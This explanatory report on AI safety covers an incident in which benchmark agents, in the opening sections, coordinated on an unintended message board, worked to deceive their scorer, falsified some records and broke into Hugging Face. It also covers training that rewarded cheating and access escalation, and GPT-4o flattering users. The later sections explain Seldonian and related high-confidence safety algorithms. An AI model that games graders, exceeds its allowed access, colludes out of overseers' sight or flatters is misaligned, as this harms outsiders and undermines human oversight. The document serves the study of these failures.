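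OpenAI said in its August 2026 report on the incident that the agents had run code inside Hugging Face's production systems, accessed limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, later told the Slush conference in Helsinki that the agents had stolen no critical data. His statement relies on Hugging Face's own judgement of which data were critical.

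Wolf also said that safety restrictions on commercial language models, which are meant to make attacks harder, had prevented Hugging Face from using these models to analyse the attack. This slowed the company's investigation, and it eventually used an open model that it could adapt and run on its own computers.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

To complete an ExploitGym task, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof that it had broken into the target software. Its instructions were to use only one specified weakness, with a warning that any other approach would fail. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be exploited in the specified way, which they had not intended.

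In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer. An agent that gave up on an impossible task would have had no reason to look for another way to pass it.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found how to produce the hidden data without completing their tasks. But the reasoning they wrote out as they worked shows that they expected the scorer to read a record of their actions and reject any answer obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to deceive the scorer, and this effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

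Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, not stealing answers. They used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The primary motive was understanding the scorer or getting its code for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts for about 30. When each agent could be assigned several motives, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records.

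OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. This overlaps with METR's explanation, since most of the agents in the sample showed both interests. But many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, and a published solution would be little use for an impossible task. This favours METR's explanation, though the figures behind it are rough.

The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Its summaries were often written from the viewpoint of the agent they described, so they may have been too favourable to that agent. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records, though only in small tests that the team found easy to recognise.

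Whichever motive was stronger, the agents did not need the attack to pass the test. OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained the data, so according to Wijk and colleagues, they could have received full marks by submitting what they already had. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* describes them as trying to defeat a control that did not exist.

### What earlier training had rewarded

The agents could not have learned to attack anyone from the scores in this test, because the test did not train them further. OpenAI looked for the origin of the behaviour in the models' earlier training and found that some forms of cheating had earned rewards.

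In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. In another task, an agent had to create a post with a particular time on a practice website, but the page had no option for setting the time. The agent gave itself wider access to the system, changed the time directly and also received a reward. In both cases, the grader checked the result but not how the agent had produced it, so training made similar behaviour more likely.

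OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs that led to the incident. Most of the cheating was less dramatic than the incident, such as looking up answers on public websites. During one run that contributed to the main research model, the agents also probed their computer systems more and more often in ways their tasks did not allow.

Training also affected how agents cooperate. OpenAI teaches its models to divide up work through an official communication tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised other ways to communicate when this tool was switched off, and training reinforced this behavior. Serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply over the same training run.

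This is the best available explanation of where the behaviour came from, but it relies on OpenAI's own review. Wijk and colleagues had no agreement with the company to examine training, so they could not confirm or dispute the explanation.

### Warnings and changes at OpenAI

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the company found that agents had taken control of an internal system. It rebuilt the system and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, the agents began the activity that led to the attack.

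OpenAI did not detect the new activity until 19 July, after Hugging Face had announced that someone had broken into its systems. As with GPT-4o, people at OpenAI had seen signs of a problem, but the work continued.

OpenAI has since restricted its research computers' access to outside networks and put stronger barriers around risky tests. It is also expanding automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning during training and testing, and aims to cover every model that has access to tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity that triggered it. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The METR investigation did not examine the planned changes, so no one has independently confirmed this claim.

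In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products reduced agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100. Earlier research by METR found that telling a model not to reward hack made almost no difference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents*. These results do not necessarily conflict, because OpenAI changed both the instructions and the surrounding software, and it measured break-ins rather than all forms of cheating.

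### How far the objective explains each case

A wrong objective explains most of what happened with GPT-4o. Approval was a poor measure of good advice, because a model could get more of it by flattering people. Optimizing for approval more effectively would probably have made the result worse. But approval was only one of several training signals, and another had previously limited flattery. OpenAI balanced these signals badly and released the model without a test that could detect the increase in flattery.

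The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain this way. The training rewards for cheating clearly measured the wrong thing, since graders checked results but not methods, which OpenAI also cared about. The objective also omitted a side effect, harm to outsiders. Infosecurity Magazine points out that agents have more reason to cheat when such harm does not count against them. An agent could damage Hugging Face without losing a point, like the robot that breaks a vase while moving a box.

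However, many of these agents did not act as if they cared only about their own scores. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only the other agents. They had not misunderstood the instructions either, since their reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. A few held back on ethical grounds, but none of the agents in the records tried to alert a human.

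The test conditions help explain this. OpenAI's models had learned to cooperate in small groups through an official tool, but in the test they encountered hundreds of other agents on a board that nobody had intended to create. OpenAI says this fell outside the models' typical training conditions, which makes it a distribution shift. Habits that had produced minor cheating in training led to an attack on a real company once the agents had impossible tasks, plenty of time and one another's help. Poor isolation was also a necessary cause, because better barriers would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face.

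The two cases also differ in who could object. ChatGPT's users, whose approval had made the model flatter them, could see the result and complain, so OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Hugging Face had no part in scoring the agents and did not know the test was taking place.

OpenAI plans to add more reward signals that discourage unsafe behaviour during training. This could reduce cheating, but someone still has to decide how much weight each signal gets. GPT-4o became sycophantic when a signal that discouraged flattery lost influence. A developer could instead set a statistical limit on how often a model may give harmful answers and not release any model that exceeds it.

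## Algorithms that return a solution only after testing it against a stated limit

To hold back harmful models, a developer needs a way to measure the harm and a way to tell a safe model from one that looked safe by luck. Thomas and colleagues proposed building both into the training algorithm. The user specifies how to measure the harm and how much is acceptable, and the algorithm returns either a solution that has passed a statistical test or no solution. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who makes probabilistic predictions about the future.

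### What the user specifies

In ordinary training, a user can discourage a harm with a soft constraint, a penalty added to the objective function, but has to guess how much weight to give it. The user of a Seldonian algorithm instead supplies a function g and a tolerance δ. The function measures how much harm a solution does, and it is above zero when the harm exceeds the user's limit. The tolerance is the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm will return a solution that exceeds the limit. Together they form a behavioural constraint:

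Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the training data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns after training on D. Suppose a university wants a model to have similar false negative rates (FNR) for men and women, no more than 10 percentage points apart. It would set

g(θ) = |FNR(men) − FNR(women)| − 0.10

The algorithm checks whether a solution meets this limit, so the university does not need to know which ones do. UMass describes an interface where the user types a formula much like this one. If a harm is hard to write as a formula, the user can instead mark the past cases in which it occurred.

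The designer of the algorithm has the harder task of making the guarantee hold for any g the user might choose. Thomas and colleagues think this is the right division of labour, because many users are experts in medicine or hiring but not in statistics. They write the designer's problem as

arg max f(a), over all a in A, subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every constraint i

A is the set of algorithms the designer considers, and f now scores a whole algorithm instead of one solution. Designers can rarely find the best algorithm in A, so the framework requires only that they choose one that meets the constraints and aim for a high score on f.

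*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the work, states that it is generally impossible to guarantee that a machine learning algorithm will never cause undesirable behaviour. The guarantee these algorithms give therefore allows for some failures.

### Choosing a candidate and testing it

A simpler method can return a harmful solution that looks safe by luck. It trains many solutions, discards those that look harmful in the data, and returns the most accurate of the rest. Suppose 20 solutions all exceed the limit and each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to meet it. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one appears safe is 64 per cent, and training usually compares far more than 20 solutions.

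The regression algorithm that Thomas and colleagues designed avoids this problem in three steps:

1. It splits the data at random, with 20 per cent for choosing a solution and 80 per cent for testing it.
2. It uses the smaller part to choose one candidate, the solution with the lowest error among those it expects to pass the test.
3. It runs a safety test on the larger part. From these records it calculates an upper limit on the candidate's harm, and it returns the candidate only if this upper limit is within the user's limit.

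The algorithm chooses the candidate without using the test records, so the candidate cannot have benefited from chance patterns in them. In the second step, the number of test records is already fixed, so the algorithm can roughly predict the upper limit. One version doubles the margin of error in this prediction, because a solution chosen for doing well on one set of records will probably do worse on another.

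If the candidate fails the test, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". This may mean that there was too little data for the tolerance the user chose, or that no solution can meet the constraints. For example, a user might demand that a risk score have nearly the same positive predictive value and error rates for two groups with very different rates of reoffending. Chouldechova proved that an imperfect score cannot do this, so the algorithm should nearly always return "No Solution Found".

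Returning "No Solution Found" is safe only if the user has something to fall back on, such as an existing treatment plan or a human reviewer. Thomas and colleagues accept that their framework may not work where someone has to make a new decision even when the algorithm finds no solution. An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would meet every constraint, so a designer has to judge a Seldonian algorithm by how often it finds a useful solution as well as how rarely it fails.

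### A worked safety test

Suppose the university sets δ at 0.05 and the candidate misses 20 per cent of the men and 22 per cent of the women who would do well. The observed gap is 0.02, far below the limit of 0.10, but the true gap could be larger. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for an average of n independent values between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average is no higher than

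observed average + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Subtracting the same margin gives a lower bound. The algorithm needs an upper and a lower bound for each sex, four in all, because either rate could be the higher one. It allows each bound a failure probability of δ/4, or 0.0125, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.05.

| | 1,000 relevant cases per group | 2,000 relevant cases per group |
|---|---|---|
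| Margin on each rate | 4.7 points | 3.3 points |
| Lower bound for men | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Upper bound for women | 26.7% | 25.3% |
| Upper limit on the gap | 0.114 | 0.086 |
| Result | No Solution Found | Candidate returned |

The candidate has the same observed error rates in both columns, but only the larger sample rules out a gap above 0.10 with enough confidence. Passing would take about 1,370 relevant cases per group, or about 3,500 if the observed gap were 0.05.

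The false negative rate is calculated only from people who would do well, so only they count as relevant cases. If one student in five does well, 1,370 relevant cases per group requires about 6,850 men and 6,850 women in the test data alone. Amsterdam's 3,400 past investigations would have been too few for the same test of Smart Check, even if the city had used all of them for testing.

Hoeffding's inequality needs so much data because it has to hold for every possible distribution. Student's t-test gives a smaller margin by assuming that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is often nearly true in large samples. In the example, with 1,000 cases per group, this kind of approximation would give an upper limit of about 0.078, so the candidate would pass. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such assumptions quasi-Seldonian. In a test on simulated job applicants, their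 strict algorithm needed about 300,000 records to return a solution more than half the time, while the quasi-Seldonian version needed about 10,000.

The t-test's approximation is risky when the harm is rare. If a harm affects 2 per cent of people and a test covers 50 people, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of the 50 will be harmed. The sample would then have no variation, so the t-test would put the upper limit on the rate of harm at zero, while Hoeffding's inequality would put it at about 17 per cent. Thomas and colleagues say that designers should state their assumptions clearly, but a user who is not a statistician may not know when those assumptions fail.

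Thomas and colleagues oppose dropping the constraint when a user has too little data for either test. They suggest a weaker guarantee, that nobody could use the same data to show with high confidence that the solution breaks the limit. This would protect the user against a charge of negligence, but it would do much less for the people affected, because with little data almost any solution would meet the guarantee.

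### What the tolerance means

If many users drew separate data sets from the same population and trained the same algorithm on them, the share who received a solution that exceeds the limit would be at most about δ, the tolerance. This is different from the probability that a solution will harm someone, because a particular solution either exceeds the limit or does not, and only the data are random.

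The number of people a solution may harm depends on the limit in g. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a tumour classifier with a 0.1 per cent limit on false negatives. A classifier that meets this limit could still miss 100 of every 100,000 malignant tumours. If δ is 0.05, the algorithm has at most a 5 per cent chance of returning a classifier that exceeds the limit.

δ limits the probability that a run returns a solution exceeding the limit, counting runs that return no solution. The share of returned solutions that exceed the limit can therefore be higher than δ. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run the algorithm with δ at 0.05, and 900 of them get "No Solution Found". The guarantee allows about 50 bad solutions, which could be half of the 100 that the algorithm returned. The share would probably be much lower with Hoeffding's inequality, which is so conservative that the strict algorithm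 never exceeded the limit in the tests on simulated applicants. But a user who has received a solution cannot assume that it is safe with 95 per cent probability.

Each constraint also has its own tolerance. With five constraints at 0.05 each, the chance that the solution breaks at least one could be as high as 25 per cent. A user who wants to keep that chance to 5 per cent could set each tolerance at 0.01, but the algorithm would then need more data.

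### Predicting grades in Brazil

Thomas and colleagues first tried the framework on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, where three standard methods had favoured men by about 0.3 grade points. They ran quasi-Seldonian algorithms with the limit set at 0.05 points and δ at 0.05. The gap fell to between 0.01 and 0.03 points, and the algorithms always returned a solution. Their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

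With a penalty alone, the gap was still 0.26 points at a weight of 0.1, but 0.04 at a weight of 1. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm that also used the penalty had a gap of 0.03 with a weight of 0.1, so a poor choice of weight did little harm once the algorithm had to meet a limit.

This experiment supports the claim that the method can reduce a real disparity, but it is weak evidence about how often the method fails. The researchers trained each algorithm 43,303 times, leaving out one student each time and predicting that student's grade. The training sets were almost identical, so the runs amount to little more than one test of the guarantee.

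The next experiment was a better test of the guarantee. The algorithms predicted whether a student's grade point average would be at least 3.0, under five definitions of fairness between men and women.

| Definition | What it compares | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Shares predicted to do well, as a ratio | At least 0.80 |
| Demographic parity | Shares predicted to do well, as a difference | 0.15 |
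| Equal opportunity | False negative rates | 0.20 |
| Predictive equality | False positive rates | 0.20 |
| Equalised odds | Both error rates | 0.35 |

The researchers ran 250 trials for each definition and size of training set, each time drawing a random training set and checking the result on a larger group of other students. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the limit in fewer than 5 per cent of trials in every setting. Two existing methods for training fair classifiers, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each broke it more often in some settings.

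The comparison partly disadvantaged these methods, because neither was built for all five fairness definitions. The Fairlearn code covered demographic parity and equalised odds, and Fairness Constraints covered only disparate impact. But both returned many unfair solutions on small training sets even when the researchers used the definitions each was built for. Neither had a way to return no solution when there was too little data.

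The Seldonian algorithms often declined to return a solution when the training set was small, and some of the solutions they did return were less accurate. With enough data, their accuracy was close to that of the best alternatives. The limits were also loose. For example, a model could meet the limit for equal opportunity while missing 10 per cent of the capable men and 30 per cent of the capable women.

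### Insulin doses for simulated patients

People with type 1 diabetes do not produce enough insulin, so many inject it before meals. Too small a dose leaves their blood sugar high, while too large a dose can make it dangerously low, which can cause confusion, coma or death. A device called a bolus calculator recommends the dose. Thomas and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could safely adapt the calculator's settings to one person.

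One experiment used a simulator of human metabolism that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for early tests of diabetes treatments. Each solution was a policy, or rule for setting the dose. The objective function scored each day's blood sugar and penalised low levels. The behavioural constraint required that a new policy not cause more low blood sugar than the current one.

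Both the standard and the quasi-Seldonian algorithm had to evaluate new policies using data from days when the simulated patient had followed the current policy. They used importance sampling, which reweights past data. If a new policy would choose a certain dose twice as often as the current one, each past day with that dose counts twice. The estimate becomes unreliable when the current policy rarely chose the dose, because it then depends mostly on a few days.

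The standard algorithm returned the policy with the highest estimated score. Over 200 trials, it often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, although the objective penalised it. Some of these policies scored worse than the current one even on the objective itself, so too small a penalty cannot explain those failures. The algorithm had overestimated how well the policies would work, and picking the highest of several uncertain estimates makes this mistake more likely.

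The quasi-Seldonian algorithm compared a short list of policies fixed in advance. It tested them all on the same days, without splitting its data, and divided δ among the tests. In the 200 trials it never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. If the trials were independent, no failures in 200 suggests a true failure rate below about 1.5 per cent.

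That rate applies to the simulator, and the researchers say that neither algorithm is ready for patients. The constraint is also relative to the current policy. It stops the algorithm from making a patient's low blood sugar worse, but if that policy already causes too much low blood sugar, the algorithm may not reduce it.

### How a solution can pass the test and still do harm

A safety test covers only the harms that someone has named, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge. Amsterdam did not test Smart Check for bias against parents, and OpenAI's required tests did not cover flattery. Users can add constraints for other harms they think of, but each one requires more data.

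The test also relies on the labels, so it would not have detected that the health-care score used cost in place of illness. Sometimes the labels needed for a constraint do not exist. For example, employers have no labels for rejected applicants, so no algorithm can guarantee a limit on a hiring model's false negative rate.

A model that passes the test can still exceed the limit under distribution shift, when the people it is used on differ from those in the test data. Suppose the university's model misses 34 per cent of the capable women from state schools and 10 per cent of those from private schools. If the test data contain equal numbers of both, the rate for women is 22 per cent, two points above the rate for men. If nine in ten of the capable women who later apply come from state schools, the rate rises to 31.6 per cent and the gap to 11.6 points, which is over the limit, even though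 the model has not changed and the test was correct for the people in the data.

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere and colleagues, 2022) is one attempt to extend the guarantees to this situation. In the example, a university that knew the future mix of schools could give women from state schools more weight in the test, but it could not do this for a change it did not expect.

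Some harms appear only some time after a decision. A lender could equalise its approval rates across groups by giving more loans to people who cannot repay them. The model would pass a test of demographic parity, but some of those borrowers would later default and find it harder to get credit. Weber and colleagues (2022) worked on Seldonian guarantees for such delayed effects. To test for them, a lender needs records of how earlier borrowers fared, which may take years to collect.

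Users can also weaken the guarantee by running the test repeatedly. A university that gets "No Solution Found" might change a setting and try again on the same held-back records. If every candidate exceeds the limit and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, ten independent attempts give a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes. The university could prevent this by deciding in advance to allow ten attempts and dividing δ by ten. In the worked example, the candidate with 2,000 cases per group would then have an upper limit of 0.102 and would narrowly fail. It would need about 2,090 cases per group to pass, so planning for several attempts requires much less extra data than starting again with fresh records.

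### A limit on harmful answers from language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to language models. A single reward can mix how helpful an answer is with how harmful it is. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit, but it doesn't test whether the finished model meets that limit on new prompts.

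The new method, HC-RLHF, adds this test. It first trains a candidate model against a stricter limit than the user's, so that the candidate will probably pass. The harm model then scores the candidate's answers to held-back prompts. The algorithm returns the candidate only if a t-test gives an upper bound on the average harm score that is within the user's limit.

Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on three small language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials with the smallest model and δ set to 0.1, it never returned a model that exceeded the limit. However, every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials do not show whether the test would catch an unsafe one. No failures in 30 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5 per cent, just below the 10 per cent tolerance.

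Another experiment compared HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF at five increasingly strict limits. HC-RLHF met all five, but Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest. Each method was trained only once at each limit, so luck could have affected the comparison.

The researchers also used OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful for 55 prompts and less helpful for 30. It rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful for 46 and more harmful for 29, a borderline difference that could be due to chance. Making the limit stricter did not seem to make the model less helpful, which is encouraging for developers who expect to have to choose between a stricter limit and a more helpful model.

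The guarantee limits only the average harm score, so a model can meet it and still give an extremely harmful answer. For example, if a model gives 99 answers with a harm score of −1 and one with a score of +50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. A developer could limit the share of harmful answers instead, but that takes a lot of testing if the share has to be small. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers are harmful, a developer would need about 30,000 test answers, none of them harmful.

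The limit also has no fixed meaning on the harm model's scale. The harm model learns from pairs of answers in which people marked one as more harmful. If the two answers have harm scores C₁ and C₂, the model predicts that people will pick the first as more harmful with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(C₁ − C₂))

The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change them. Safe RLHF used extra training terms to push harmful and harmless answers apart, but Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out. Without them, the formula doesn't set zero as the boundary between harmful and harmless, so a user would have to look at actual answers to choose a sensible limit.

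Both training and testing use this harm model, which is a proxy for people's judgement. If the language model learns to write harmful answers that the harm model scores as safe, the safety test will miss them too. People could check for this by rating some of the held-back answers. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that the prompts stay the same after release, but note that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

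### Using an old policy to restrain a new one

A safety test either accepts a new solution or rejects it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise by using an existing policy with acceptable risk to regulate a new, untested one. The user sets a risk tolerance α, and the method determines how far the new policy may depart from the old one.

The method caps the new policy's probability of choosing each action at β times the old policy's, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100 per cent. In the invented example below, the old policy chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 per cent, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 per cent. The actions cause harm 1, 2 and 20 per cent of the time, respectively.

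| Cap β | A | B | C | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (same as the old policy) | 70% | 25% | 5% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 4.7% |
| 10 (same as the new policy) | 20% | 30% | 50% | 10.8% |

Of these four caps, 2 is the highest that a user who tolerates a 5 per cent risk could choose. In practice nobody knows the risk of each action, so the method estimates it by reweighting records from the old policy, much as the insulin algorithm did. With the cap at 2, action C is 3.3 times as likely as under the old policy, so each past use of C counts 3.3 times. As a precaution, the method also adds one imaginary case with the worst possible outcome. It raises β step by step from the safest value and stops before the estimated risk exceeds α.

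Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss L, which measures the harm from the next action, satisfies

E[L] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

B is the worst possible loss, and ε measures the proportional change in the chosen β if one past case were different. With plenty of data, ε should be small, so the risk should be close to α or below it. The proof assumes exact weights, but these take too long to calculate, so the researchers use approximations.

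This guarantee is an average over all the data sets the method might have received, whereas a Seldonian guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns a bad solution. With α at 5 per cent, the method could still meet its guarantee if one data set in ten led to a policy with a 40 per cent risk and the other nine led to policies with a 1 per cent risk. A company with many similar deployments might accept this, but a patient whose device had the 40 per cent policy would not. The method also requires the old policy's risk to be acceptable and new cases to resemble past ones.

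Prinster and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, where an algorithm had to choose which records to learn from while avoiding those marked off limits. The method kept violations at the target of 20 per cent and still reduced prediction errors, sometimes by more than an unrestricted algorithm did. In simulated molecular design, more than 80 per cent of the new policy's proposals became unusable without the cap. With the cap, the researchers could control this share, and some moderate limits led to slightly better designs because the policy wasted fewer attempts. These limits still allowed over 60 per cent of proposals to be unusable. That may be acceptable when the harm is a wasted experiment, but the results give little evidence of how the method would perform under the strict limits needed to protect patients.

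They also tested a related method on stored answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, had given to medical questions. The method removed claims with low confidence scores to keep the share of false claims among the rest within a chosen limit. It met every limit tested and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, often many more. The method adjusts a filter on the answers, so this result does not show that a cap on a language model's policy would work as well.

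### Use outside research

These experiments used stored records, simulators or small models trained for research, and none put a solution into use. Thomas and colleagues call their grade and insulin experiments proofs of principle, and UMass says the aim is to encourage better algorithms, not to promote these particular ones. UMass also describes related work on loan repayment, crime prediction and an online tutorial. That work used real data, but UMass presents it as research.

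Companies have taken some interest. One of Chittepu's co-authors works at Sony AI, and several of Prinster's co-authors work or used to work at the biotechnology company Genentech. Neither paper reports that a company uses its method in a product, but a company could do so without announcing it.

Meta's limit on skewed housing adverts operated on a live platform, but it came with no guarantee about the probability of failure. There is still no published record of a Seldonian algorithm deciding who gets a loan, a job or a dose of insulin, so there is no measurement of how often such a guarantee holds once people begin to respond to the decisions.
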